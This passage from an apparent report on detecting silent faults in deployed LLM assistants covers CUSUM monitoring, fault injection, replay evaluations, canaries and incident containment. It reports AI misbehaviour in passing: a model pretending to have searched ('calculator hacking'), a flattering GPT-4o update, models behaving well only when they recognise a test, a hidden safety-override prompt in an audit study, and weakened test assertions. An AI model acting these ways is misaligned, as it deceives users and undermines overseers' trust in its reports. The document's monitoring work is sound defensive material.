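1. Score each judged answer by its *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how much more likely the result is during the fault than in normal service. A flag scores ln(2.62% ÷ 2%) = +0.27. An answer without a flag scores ln(97.38% ÷ 98%) = −0.0064.
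2. Add the score to the total. In normal service, the judge flags one answer in 50, so the many small negative scores outweigh the occasional +0.27 and the total tends to fall. During the fault, it flags one in 38, and the total tends to rise.
3. If the total drops below zero, reset it to zero. Otherwise, months of normal service would push it so far down that a fault would take months to bring it back up.
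4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

If Wₙ is the total after n answers and ℓₙ is the latest score, then

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), with W₀ = 0

The average score per answer during the fault is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how different the two situations look to the monitor:

D(p₁‖p₀) = p₁ ln(p₁ / p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))

The total rises by an average of D(p₁‖p₀) per answer, so it takes about h / D(p₁‖p₀) answers to reach the threshold h. For the shop's judge, D is about 0.0009 and h is 6.3, which gives a delay of about 7,000 answers, or 3.5 days. This estimate is about half a day too long because it ignores the resets at zero, which raise the total.

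Another formula would not do much better with the same flags. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case average delay approaches the shortest possible as false alarms become rarer. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that later work proved CUSUM exactly optimal by that measure. These results assume independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change. If those assumptions hold, the shop can detect a change much sooner only by accepting more false alarms or getting more information per day.

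CUSUM can also work within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to detect when a model starts making things up, while the text is still appearing on the user's screen. By the paper's calculation, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate needs at least about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words) on average to detect the change, but the detectors it compares are far slower.

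### The price in false alarms

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with simulated data. After 500 observations, the average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations after it happened. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

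Statisticians measure false alarms by the *average run length*, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when no change occurs. The standard guarantee is that the average run length is at least e^h. If the shop accepts one false alarm a year, or one in 730,000 judged answers, it can set h = ln(730,000) = 13.5, which gives a delay of 7.5 days.

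This guarantee is very conservative for small shifts. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky calculated run lengths numerically in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009). For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, a threshold at which e^h is 49 gave an average run length of 10,000, about 200 times the guaranteed length. At that threshold, CUSUM detected the shift after 605 observations on average. An engineer who relied on the guarantee to get the same run length would choose a threshold more than twice as high and wait more than twice as long to detect the shift.

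Pepelyshev and Polunchenko (2015), in *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods*, give a closer approximation, in which the main term is e^h divided by D and a correction factor. D is tiny for faint changes, so false alarms are much rarer than e^h suggests. The shop can use this to choose a lower threshold:

| False alarms accepted | Threshold from the guarantee | Delay | Threshold from the closer approximation | Delay |
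|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 11.0 | 6.1 days | 3.9 | 2.2 days |
| One a year | 13.5 | 7.5 days | 6.3 | 3.5 days |

Even with one false alarm a month, CUSUM takes about seven times the 7.5-hour budget to detect the fault. It is still faster than simple counting. If the shop counted flags in separate blocks of 7,900 answers, it would have a false alarm about every eight years and take between five and six days on average to detect the fault. CUSUM would take about four days with equally rare false alarms. Counting is slower because a fault usually starts partway through a block, and even a full block misses it one time in five.

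The number of false alarms also affects how seriously staff take the next alarm. If the shop has four real faults a year and the monitor catches all of them, one false alarm a month means only 4 of 16 alarms are real. With one false alarm a year, 4 of 5 are real, and the extra delay is only 1.3 days.

### Where the calculations break down

The calculations treat answers as independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model's outputs are dependent, because users react to earlier answers and the context keeps changing. If the shop judges whole conversations of five answers each, and the judge's wrong flags within a conversation have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of the count doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2). The test then needs about eight days instead of four. Choosing single answers at random mostly avoids this, since two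 answers from one conversation will rarely be in the same 1% sample. Xie and colleagues also describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, but it requires a model of how each result depends on earlier ones.

A moving baseline is harder to deal with. The shop's running total tends to rise whenever the judge flags more than about 2.3% of answers, whatever the reason. If customers ask harder questions one week and the judge's wrong flags rise from 2% to 2.5%, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm although nothing is broken. If wrong flags fall to 1.5% in an easy week, the fault raises the total share of flags only to 2.1%, so the running total tends to fall and the monitor may miss the fault. Xie points to research on control charts for groups of AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents or their inputs change. Comparing the old and new versions over the same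 hours partly avoids the problem.

The shop also has to guess the size of the fault in advance, because the scores depend on p₁. Pepelyshev and Polunchenko cite experiments in which a close relative of CUSUM became much slower to detect a change when its designers ignored their uncertainty about that change. A *generalised likelihood ratio* test compares many possible sizes and uses the one that best fits the data. The test usually can't be run by updating a single total, so past answers have to be rechecked as new ones arrive, and in practice engineers limit it to a recent window.

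Checking many slices of the service at once multiplies the false alarms. If the shop splits its flags by version, platform, route, language and customer group separately, it has 29 slices to watch. Testing each slice daily at three standard deviations would produce a false alarm about every 26 days, compared with one every two years for a single daily count. False alarms also become more frequent if an engineer checks a four-day count every hour and stops as soon as it looks bad, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. CUSUM's run length already accounts for a check after every answer.

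The usual correction divides the acceptable number of false alarms among the slices. For one false alarm a year across all 29, each slice may have one every 29 years, which raises each CUSUM threshold by about ln(29) = 3.4. Splitting can still make detection much faster. Suppose all the faulty answers come from one of the ten routes, giving it a fault rate of 8%. The judge reads only 200 answers a day from that route, but each provides about 60 times as much evidence as an answer from the whole service. Even with the conservative guarantee, the monitor would detect the fault in about 1.3 days, compared with 7.5 days for the whole service. If the fault is spread evenly over the routes, splitting only delays detection, so the shop should also monitor the total.

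More data doesn't help if the judge can't recognise the fault. Suppose its instructions don't mention refund deadlines, and it flags answers with wrong deadlines no more often than good answers. The share of flags then stays at 2% and D is zero, so the expected delay is infinite, ignoring false alarms. If the judge recognised 10% of the wrong deadlines, the 7,900-answer test would need about 710,000 answers, or nearly a year. The delays in this section therefore apply only to faults that somebody told a checker to look for, directly or through broad criteria.

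### Shortening the delay

The shop can get its evidence faster by judging more answers, using a better judge, or concentrating on the answers most likely to be faulty. The table uses the same test, with a threshold of three standard deviations and an 80% chance of detection.

| What the shop changes | Judged answers needed | Time to detect | Faulty answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,900 | 4 days | 6,300 |
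| Judges 10% of traffic | 7,900 | 9.5 hours | 630 |
| Uses a judge that catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 1,600 | 20 hours | 1,300 |
| Judges 2,000 answers a day, all about refunds | about 40 | half an hour | about 30 |
| Judges every answer after an update | 7,900 | 57 minutes | 63 |

At 0.7 cents per verdict, judging 10% of the traffic costs $140 a day and still doesn't meet the 7.5-hour limit. The shop would need to judge about 13%, for $177 a day. If containment takes four hours, it would need to judge 27%, for about $380 a day.

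Most of the better judge's advantage comes from flagging fewer good answers. Catching 95% of faults instead of 80% cuts detection time from four days to 2.8, while reducing wrong flags from 2% to 0.5% cuts it to 1.1. A firm that wants faster detection should usually reduce wrong flags first.

Judging only refund answers is so effective because one in five of them is faulty. It takes no extra verdicts. But someone has to suspect the refund answers beforehand, and the shop learns nothing about the other 96% of its answers.

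Tying alerts to each change requires less foresight. The 7,900 verdicts cost about $55 whether the shop buys them over four days or all in the hour after an update. If it buys them in that hour, 63 faulty answers get through instead of 6,300, and a harmless update has about a 1 in 740 chance of causing a false alarm. The baseline has to come from the same hour on comparable days, because people may ask different questions in the morning than at night.

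CUSUM's version of this is called a *head start*. After each update, engineers set the running total partway to the threshold instead of at zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2021), from the manual for a statistics program, notes that this speeds up the response to a fault present from the start and has little effect when there is no fault. Starting the total halfway to the shop's threshold of 6.3 roughly halves the 3.5-day delay, and each harmless update then has about a 4% chance of causing a false alarm.

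These alerts depend on knowing that something has changed. A model supplier may alter its service without telling the shop, and slow drift doesn't begin at a specific time. To catch these faults, the shop still has to rely on its ordinary daily sample and the slower CUSUM.

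## How can detection be tested before customers are exposed?

Before a release, firms test the model by asking it questions and scoring the answers. They have to test the monitor separately, which means testing everything that should reveal a later fault, including the rules, the judges, the charts and the people on call. A model can pass every evaluation and still start giving bad answers days later because of a routing change. If the monitor sends its alerts to a mailbox nobody reads, the firm will find out about the bad answers from its customers.

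There is little published evidence that monitors work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which present a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report evaluations in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside academic journals, including vendors' own claims. Firms may test their monitors without publishing the results.

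Tests can also stop working without anyone noticing. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* describes how Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the software that receives customers' requests. In April, about 98% of the tests passed, but on real traffic only about a quarter of the inputs matched those of the old software. The team found more than a hundred weakened assertions, the lines in a test that specify the required result. Similarly, a shop whose monitor has raised no alerts for six months can't tell from that alone whether its assistant is healthy or its monitor is broken.

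### A fault-injection trial

In *fault injection*, engineers introduce a known fault to see whether monitoring catches it. To avoid harming customers, the shop can send them the real answers and give the monitor a copy of the traffic in which a program has replaced some answers with faulty ones. For faults that arise inside the system, engineers break a second copy of the assistant and run questions through it. These can be synthetic questions or old ones from customers who have agreed to this use.

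| Fault | How engineers introduce it | A check that may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompt | Put a retired instruction back into the system prompt | A judge that takes the same prompt as its reference |
| Corrupted sampling | Occasionally drop the most probable next word | A benchmark, since the model often recovers from one slip |
| Misrouting | Send a fixed group of customers to a copy with the wrong settings | Probes sent from a single account |
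| Lost context | Delete the earlier messages when a customer returns after an hour | Any test that asks one question at a time |
| Slow change of tone | Tell the assistant to flatter 1% of customers in the first week, 2% in the second, and so on | A comparison of each week with the one before |

Engineers should test each fault at several rates, such as 0.08%, 0.8% and 8%. When the fault rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, a monitor that counts a judge's flags needs up to a hundred times as many answers, so catching a fault at 8% is little evidence that the monitor will catch it at 0.8%. *Evaluation Blindness* surveyed public incidents and, of those it could verify, classified 53% as silent, which is a reason to concentrate on faults that leave the servers healthy.

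A trial that includes the on-call staff could run like this:

1. One coordinator draws the fault, the rate and the starting time at random, and tells nobody on call. Some of the draws should be "no fault", or staff will learn that every odd alert in a trial week is real.
2. The clock starts when the first faulty answer reaches the monitor.
3. The coordinator records whether an alarm went off, when a person recognised the fault, how many false alarms the quiet periods produced, and how long staff took to roll back the broken copy.
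4. The coordinator keeps a list of every altered answer. If a real fault happens during the trial, its answers won't be on the list, and the trial stops.

Tests should record when the alarm goes off separately from when an engineer recognizes the problem. If the alarm goes off after 40 minutes and the engineer dismisses it, the monitor worked but the procedure failed, and buying a better judge won't fix that.

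Unlike the tabletop exercises described earlier, a hidden drill tests whether anyone notices the problem. But hidden drills wake people up, and staff who suspect a drill may respond slowly to a real incident. The usual compromise is to tell everyone that drills happen, but not when.

A few trials give only a rough estimate of how often a monitor catches faults. If it catches 18 of 20 injected faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The shop's judge needs about 7,900 answers to detect a fault rate of 0.8%, and collecting them takes four days at the normal sampling rate. If the shop uses stored traffic instead, the judge can process the answers as fast as the shop's computers allow, for about $55 a trial or $1,100 for 20.

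False alarms are harder to measure. Ninety quiet days without a false alarm only rule out rates above about 12 a year. The shop would need three years of quiet traffic without an alarm to show by experiment alone that the rate is below one a year, so it has to combine a shorter trial with the calculations in the previous section.

### Published trials

Most published trials test software, and many concern hardware and servers. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes LLMFI, a tool that introduces an error at a chosen place and moment in a language model's calculations. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) uses the same approach to test a detector for *silent data corruption*, in which a chip calculates a wrong number without reporting an error. The researchers compare the text from each run with the text from a fault-free run, so they can sort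 the injected errors into four groups by whether each one changed the text and whether the detector caught it. The shop could score its own trials this way to distinguish missed faults that would expose customers to many changed answers from nuisance alarms about faults that changed none.

*Beyond Microservices* (2026) tests tools that look for the cause of a failure in a running language model service. The researchers inject one fault at a time, such as gradually using up 8 gigabytes of extra memory on part of the service, so that they know what caused any anomaly. They treat the model as interchangeable and don't look at what it writes. Trials with single faults also would not have prepared anyone for the overlapping faults that Anthropic had to untangle in both 2025 and 2026.

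*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), which covers assistants that call other software, is a closer match to the shop's problem. It injects seven kinds of fault, including outdated context and contradictory evidence, and tests every method on the same random faults, which makes the comparison fairer. A separate test replaces a correct result with a plausible wrong one, much as the shop's search step replaced the current returns policy with an old one. But the lowest nonzero fault rate is 10% of the steps where a fault is possible, and a method that works well at that rate might never detect a fault in 0.8% of answers.

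Results are clearer for detecting secret changes to a model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for catching suppliers who alter a model without telling customers. When the researchers added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the new test and two older ones reliably detected it. When they replaced Gemma and Mistral models with versions compressed to 8 bits, all three tests detected almost nothing. This failure may be less serious than it sounds, because 8-bit versions often answer about as well as the originals, but a firm would still want to know about it.

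None of these trials measures how long an on-call engineer takes to accept that an alarm is real. But in most of the incidents described earlier, the firms spent more time deciding whether an alarm was real than waiting for one.

### Backtesting on past incidents

*Backtesting* means running today's checks on the records of an old incident to see whether they would have caught it. It takes fewer resources than a live trial and uses faults that really happened.

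After a caching bug in March 2026 made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, Anthropic reran its automated reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the bug, using two different models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. Anthropic concluded that its reviewer needed access to more repositories and began adding support for them.

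The backtest is encouraging but weak evidence. It covers one bug, and the people who chose the test knew it was there. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 objects to harmless changes, and a reviewer that objected to everything would also pass. Opus 4.7 went on sale on April 16, three weeks after the bug went live, so the backtest is better evidence about whether the model would catch future bugs than about whether Anthropic could have stopped this one.

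Hindsight generally biases backtests. For example, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process after the 2025 output corruption. That check would pass a backtest on the same incident because engineers wrote it with that in mind. A fairer test is to set the rules and thresholds using half of the old incidents, then try them on the other half, mixed with weeks in which nothing went wrong.

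Past incidents are also a biased test set. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, divides them into loud failures, such as crashes, and silent ones, which pass every health check. It argues that bug trackers and postmortems contain too few silent failures because most firms cannot detect them. A monitor that catches every past incident has therefore been tested only on the kinds of failure that someone had already managed to detect.

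### Why small regressions pass evaluations

Suppose the old version of a model answers 70% of test questions correctly and the new one 67%. For a 3-point drop, the firm needs surprisingly many questions. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33] ÷ 0.03²

or about 3,750, if the two versions answer separate sets of questions. With 500 questions each, the test would detect the drop only about one time in six.

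Firms normally give both versions the same questions, and comparing the results question by question lets them use far fewer. *When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends a method for this that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. The method counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is no worse, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either version.

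Suppose the old version of a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the new version answers 670 of the same questions correctly. If an engineer treats the scores as independent, chance alone would produce a drop this large about 7% of the time, and she might let it pass. But suppose the individual answers show that 65 got worse and 35 got better. If changes were equally likely in either direction, 65 or more of the 100 would be for the worse only about once in 570 tests, so the new version is almost certainly worse.

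The number of questions needed for the paired test is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × flip rate ÷ drop²

With a flip rate of 10%, that is about 870 questions instead of 3,750. *When LLMs get significantly worse*, a paper by Amazon researchers, describes a method that could attribute drops as small as 0.3 percentage points to real damage. In tests for both misses and false alarms, the method flagged damaged models and did not flag changes that provably leave a model's quality alone. The paper also recommends removing questions that almost never flip, since these cost money and add no information. For one large test set, removing nearly half of the questions kept most of the flips.

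This helps explain why Anthropic's first tests of its instruction to keep answers short missed the 3% drop that a later evaluation showed. Anthropic gives no sample sizes, so it is unclear whether the earlier evaluations were too small or measured the wrong things. If a firm runs 20 evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm risk, one will fail by chance on average. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two different models each dropped 3% on the same evaluation.

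The shop's fault would lower the score even less, by 0.8 points if the test questions mirror real traffic and the old version gets 90% right. Detecting that drop takes about 23,000 questions per version if each version answers a separate set, or about 3,400 if both answer the same questions and 2.8% of answers change between right and wrong. A test of 50 refund questions checked against the current policy would work better than either, because one refund answer in five is wrong and the chance that all 50 would be right is about 1 in 70,000.

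### Evaluations built from real traffic

Somebody has to think of asking 50 refund questions, and test writers tend to think of the problems they have already had. Replaying real conversations avoids some of this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and remove identifying details.
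2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Have an automated auditor search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have model judges count the known kinds.
5. After the release, run the same judges on real traffic and compare the results with the predictions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the rates of misbehaviour predicted before a model's release with the true rates, an unusual step that tests the evaluation too. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or as 6.7.

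OpenAI's older method was to test models with prompts that had caused trouble before. For misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose rate changed by at least half, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues had also predicted that replay would beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, but the two did about equally well overall because most rates hardly changed between the versions. Replay did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by half or more, which are the ones a firm needs to know about. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

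The replay's largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the live service rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

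That finding applies to the shop, where replaying last month's questions through the new version will reveal the wrong refund deadlines only if the replay uses the same search step, with the same outdated policy in its files. If engineers save time by giving the model a copy of the current policy instead, the test will miss the fault.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find faults nobody was looking for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. But the audit was a backtest of a single, relatively common behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit for detecting rare behaviours at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

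Models are also less likely to recognise a test when it uses real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real users or an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with nearly 100% of conventional tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly compares safety tests with live traffic by how often the model remarks that it is in a test, but warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Recognising the test doesn't affect a compiler bug, but it could cause an evaluation to miss bad behaviour in a model that behaves well only in tests.

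People outside OpenAI usually can't replay its private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small firm with little traffic of its own might find this useful as a first check on a new supplier.

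### The canary calculation

A canary release exposes only a few real customers to an update. Suppose the shop gives its faulty update to 1% of its traffic, or 2,000 answers a day, and its judge checks every answer. The judge needs the same 7,900 answers as before, so detection still takes about four days. In that time, about 63 faulty answers reach customers instead of 6,300.

| Release | Time to detect | Faulty answers before detection | Faulty answers during four hours of containment |
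|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 1% judged | 4 days | 6,300 | 267 |
| All traffic, every answer judged | 57 minutes | 63 | 267 |
| 10% canary, every answer judged | 9.5 hours | 63 | 27 |
| 5% canary, every answer judged | 19 hours | 63 | 13 |
| 1% canary, every answer judged | 4 days | 63 | 3 |

The middle column is 63 in every row where the judge checks all the new version's answers, because the judge needs 7,900 answers to detect the fault, wherever they come from. The canary protects customers during containment. If the shop released the update to everyone and judged every answer, it would detect the fault within an hour but let 267 more faulty answers through while staff arranged the rollback. With a 5% canary, even a slow rollback would let few more through.

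These figures assume the shop knows how often its judge flags good answers. If that rate changes from week to week, the shop should compare the canary with an equally large sample of the old version's answers from the same days. The old version's count also varies by chance, so the test needs about 17,100 answers from each version. A 1% canary would take eight and a half days and let through about 137 faulty answers, well under the limit of 500. The test has only an 80% chance of catching a faulty update, so one in five would pass the canary and go to everyone.

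Published advice on canaries roughly matches this, provided the firm judges enough answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At 5% for 24 hours, the shop would get 10,000 answers, enough for the test if it judges them all. If it judged its usual 1%, it would have 100 answers and expect two or three flags, with or without the fault. User feedback wouldn't help much either, because the canary would produce only 80 faulty answers in a day, and in the shop's exercise the first complaint came after 667.

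*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends both fixed tests and a canary because they fail in different ways. A change can do well on a carefully chosen test set and badly on the odd documents that real customers send. The paper also recommends rolling back a failing canary automatically. Automatic rollback suits a canary especially well because a false alarm only returns a few customers to the previous working version.

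### What shadow deployments and canaries miss

In a shadow deployment, customers never see the new version's answers, so their follow-up messages are replies to the old version. A fault that builds up over a conversation, such as growing agreement with whatever the customer says, therefore can't develop. The shop also can't let the shadow version carry out real refunds, or customers would be paid twice.

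Canaries solve both problems but may miss faults that depend on scale. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), and a canary server with little traffic may never form a batch of those sizes.

Some faults take time to appear. The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour canary could not have shown it. The shop's problem is worse because some customers discover a wrong refund deadline only a month later, long after any reasonable canary has ended.

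A load balancing change worsened Anthropic's routing bug more than three weeks after the bug first appeared. Testing a new version does little to catch problems caused by settings changed later. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt and changes in what people asked probably both contributed, though the study can't separate their effects. A firm that tests only new models misses much of the variation its customers experience, so changes to prompts, routing rules and retrieved documents need their own canaries.

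Canary releases are worst at catching faults that users like. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update was in effect a canary release, and a longer or larger test would only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. Testers can address this by judging the release on something other than user approval, such as how the model responds to prompts that invite flattery.

Tests before release will still miss some failures. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures emerge only when a model receives the full range of real requests, and describes using a reasoning model to find them from how users respond. This method can find failures only after customers have seen the faulty answers.

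### What the developers promised to change

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat behaviour problems, including those with personality, deception and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.

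The clearest sign that OpenAI has followed through is its use of the replay method. In June 2026, it said that it had begun using the method in pre-release reviews and that the results had influenced some deployment decisions, but it gave no example of a launch they had stopped. Its account of the review process mentions targeted evaluations and attacks by testers, but not an alpha phase. GPT-5.5 is a small test of the promise about behaviour. OpenAI added an instruction to address the model's goblin habit and did not block the launch. That was probably proportionate, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a harmful habit that users enjoyed.

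In September 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, better tools for investigating complaints, and quality tests that run continuously on the live service. Six months later, its evaluations failed to reproduce the problems that Claude Code users were reporting. The new faults were in the coding product, which the promised tests didn't cover, and not in the service that runs the model. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the service was unaffected, as one would expect if those tests were working there.

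Anthropic made a second set of promises in April 2026. It said that more of its staff would use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It would also gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with a *soak period* in which the change runs on a limited scale before expanding.

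There is some evidence of more cautious releases since then. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August to speed up Anthropic's apps. Engineers put risky changes behind switches so they could turn each one off separately, and released the riskiest to employees first. The team says none of the more than 3,000 changes caused a customer incident or a rollback. But these changes were meant to improve an app's speed, which engineers can measure precisely. The claim also covers only incidents that somebody had noticed by late September, and one of the Claude Code faults had lasted 34 days.

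In September, Anthropic again chose medium as the default reasoning effort, this time for Opus 5.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*, the new model at medium effort matched or beat the previous one at high effort in Anthropic's tests of coding and knowledge work. Anthropic's tests before the March change had shown a slight loss. The new result is a better basis for a decision, but Anthropic was testing its own model, and the article doesn't mention a soak period. Apps that have never set an effort level get the lower default when they switch to Opus 5.5, so a firm like the shop would need to run its own canary to find out whether its refund answers had got worse.

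## What should happen between the alarm and the repair?

An alarm doesn't protect customers until someone acts on it. In the shop's exercise, customers kept receiving wrong refund deadlines for four hours after the team recognised the fault, mostly because the engineer was waiting for permission to roll back the update. A full response starts with confirming the alarm, setting its severity and putting one person in charge. The firm then contains the fault, saves the evidence, finds the cause and repairs it. Afterwards it watches for a recurrence, remedies the harm to customers and publishes what it learned. Some of these steps overlap, and the search for the cause can continue for weeks after customers are safe.

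### Confirming the alarm

An engineer doesn't have to reproduce a fault to confirm it. In the exercise, her five failed attempts to reproduce it proved little. She would learn more by reading answers the monitor has already flagged. While the fault is active, about 24% of the answers flagged by the shop's judge contain a wrong deadline, so twenty recent ones would include about five, and the chance of finding none is only 0.4%. Reading twenty answers takes perhaps ten minutes. She would need to check them against the current returns policy, not against whatever the search step retrieved.

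*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar quick review, followed by an estimate of severity and urgency. This document, NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, is the US standards agency's main guide to incident response. It also advises firms to take reports from outsiders seriously, which matters here because customers gave the first warning in most of the published cases.

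The engineer should declare an incident before she is certain there is one. Microsoft argues that escalating unnecessarily does little harm while escalating late can do a great deal, so managers shouldn't penalise staff for raising a concern that proves unfounded.

### Severity and authority

Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive. For a faulty assistant, severity depends mainly on how many faulty answers it gives per hour, how much one of them harms a customer who believes it, and whether the firm can undo that harm. The refund fault produces 67 faulty answers an hour, and the shop can make up for most of them with money. An answer that calls a recalled battery safe belongs in the top severity grade even if the assistant gives it only once.

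First estimates of an incident's scope tend to miss part of the problem. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders search only superficially for other affected systems, the incident can continue unnoticed in the ones they miss. In 2025, for example, output corruption in Anthropic's models continued on Sonnet 4 for days after it had ended on Opus 4.1. The shop should check whether the old holiday policy has also affected answers about exchanges and gift cards.

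One person, usually called the *incident commander*, makes the decisions. According to Microsoft, the commander combines the specialists' reports and need not be the best engineer. The firm also has to decide in advance who may stop what. A sensible rule is to give more people authority over actions that are easy to reverse. Any engineer on call at the shop could roll back an update or replace refund answers with fixed text, while only the commander or a deputy could shut down the whole assistant. In the exercise, this rule would have removed the wait for approval.

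### Ways to contain a fault

The times in the table are rough estimates for a firm that has prepared each method beforehand.

| Method | Time to take effect | Side effects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch: add an instruction to the system prompt | Minutes to an hour | Can change answers that were right | The model ignores the instruction, or the fault is in the servers |
| Feature switch: turn off one function | Seconds to minutes | Customers lose that function | The fault extends beyond the function |
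| Rollback | Minutes if the old version is still running, a day or more if not | Removes the update's improvements and security fixes too | The update didn't cause the fault, or the old version has it as well |
| Fallback to fixed replies | Minutes | No help with unusual questions | The fixed text is out of date, or the software doesn't recognise the question |
| Fallback to staff | Minutes to hours | Longer waits and higher labour costs | There are too few staff |
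| Full shutdown | Seconds to minutes | Nobody gets an answer | Phone lines overload, and other software that relies on the assistant breaks |

OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by patching the prompt and then rolling back the model. A prompt patch is often the quickest way to reduce a problem with tone, but it is a poor fix for a compiler bug, which can make the server drop the right word regardless of the prompt.

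Rolling back the software may not fix a system that retrieves documents. If the shop's update also rebuilt the search index, the new index stays in place after the rollback, and the assistant may keep finding the holiday policy. The shop therefore has to save the software, prompt, settings and index together as one version.

The cost of containment varies widely. The shop estimates that one faulty answer in ten leads to a $60 refund, so the fault costs about $6 per faulty answer, or $400 an hour. Suppose answering a question takes a staff member five minutes and costs $3. Sending all refund questions to staff would take about 28 people and cost $1,000 an hour, more than the fault. After a full shutdown, the shop would need nearly 700 people to answer every question, at $25,000 an hour. A fixed reply that says "30 days for most brands" and links to the returns page costs almost nothing.

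The same figures show how sure the shop has to be before it acts. If p is the probability that the fault is real, containment saves money when

p × cost of the fault per hour > cost of containment per hour

If a rollback costs the shop $20 an hour in lost improvements, it pays off once the fault is more than 5% likely. Sending refund questions to staff wouldn't pay off even if the shop were certain of the fault. But this calculation leaves out lost trust. For the recalled battery, even a small probability of a fault would justify taking the whole topic away from the assistant.

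Software can respond to some faults by itself. The shop's rule on refund deadlines is fast and rarely raises a false alarm. If it automatically switched refund answers to the fixed reply, only about 11 faulty answers would usually reach customers.

### Acting before the cause is known

The shop can contain a fault without knowing its cause, as long as it knows where the fault appears. Knowing that refund answers are sometimes wrong is enough to justify using the fixed reply. Microsoft recommends being able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. It then recommends widening the protection over the next 24 hours and repairing the source over days or weeks.

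Waiting for an explanation can let many faulty answers through. Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the bug that made Claude Code discard its reasoning. If the shop left its assistant running during a week-long investigation, the assistant would give 11,200 faulty answers. If the shop's fault rate were as high as Anthropic's at its worst, even Microsoft's hour would be too long.

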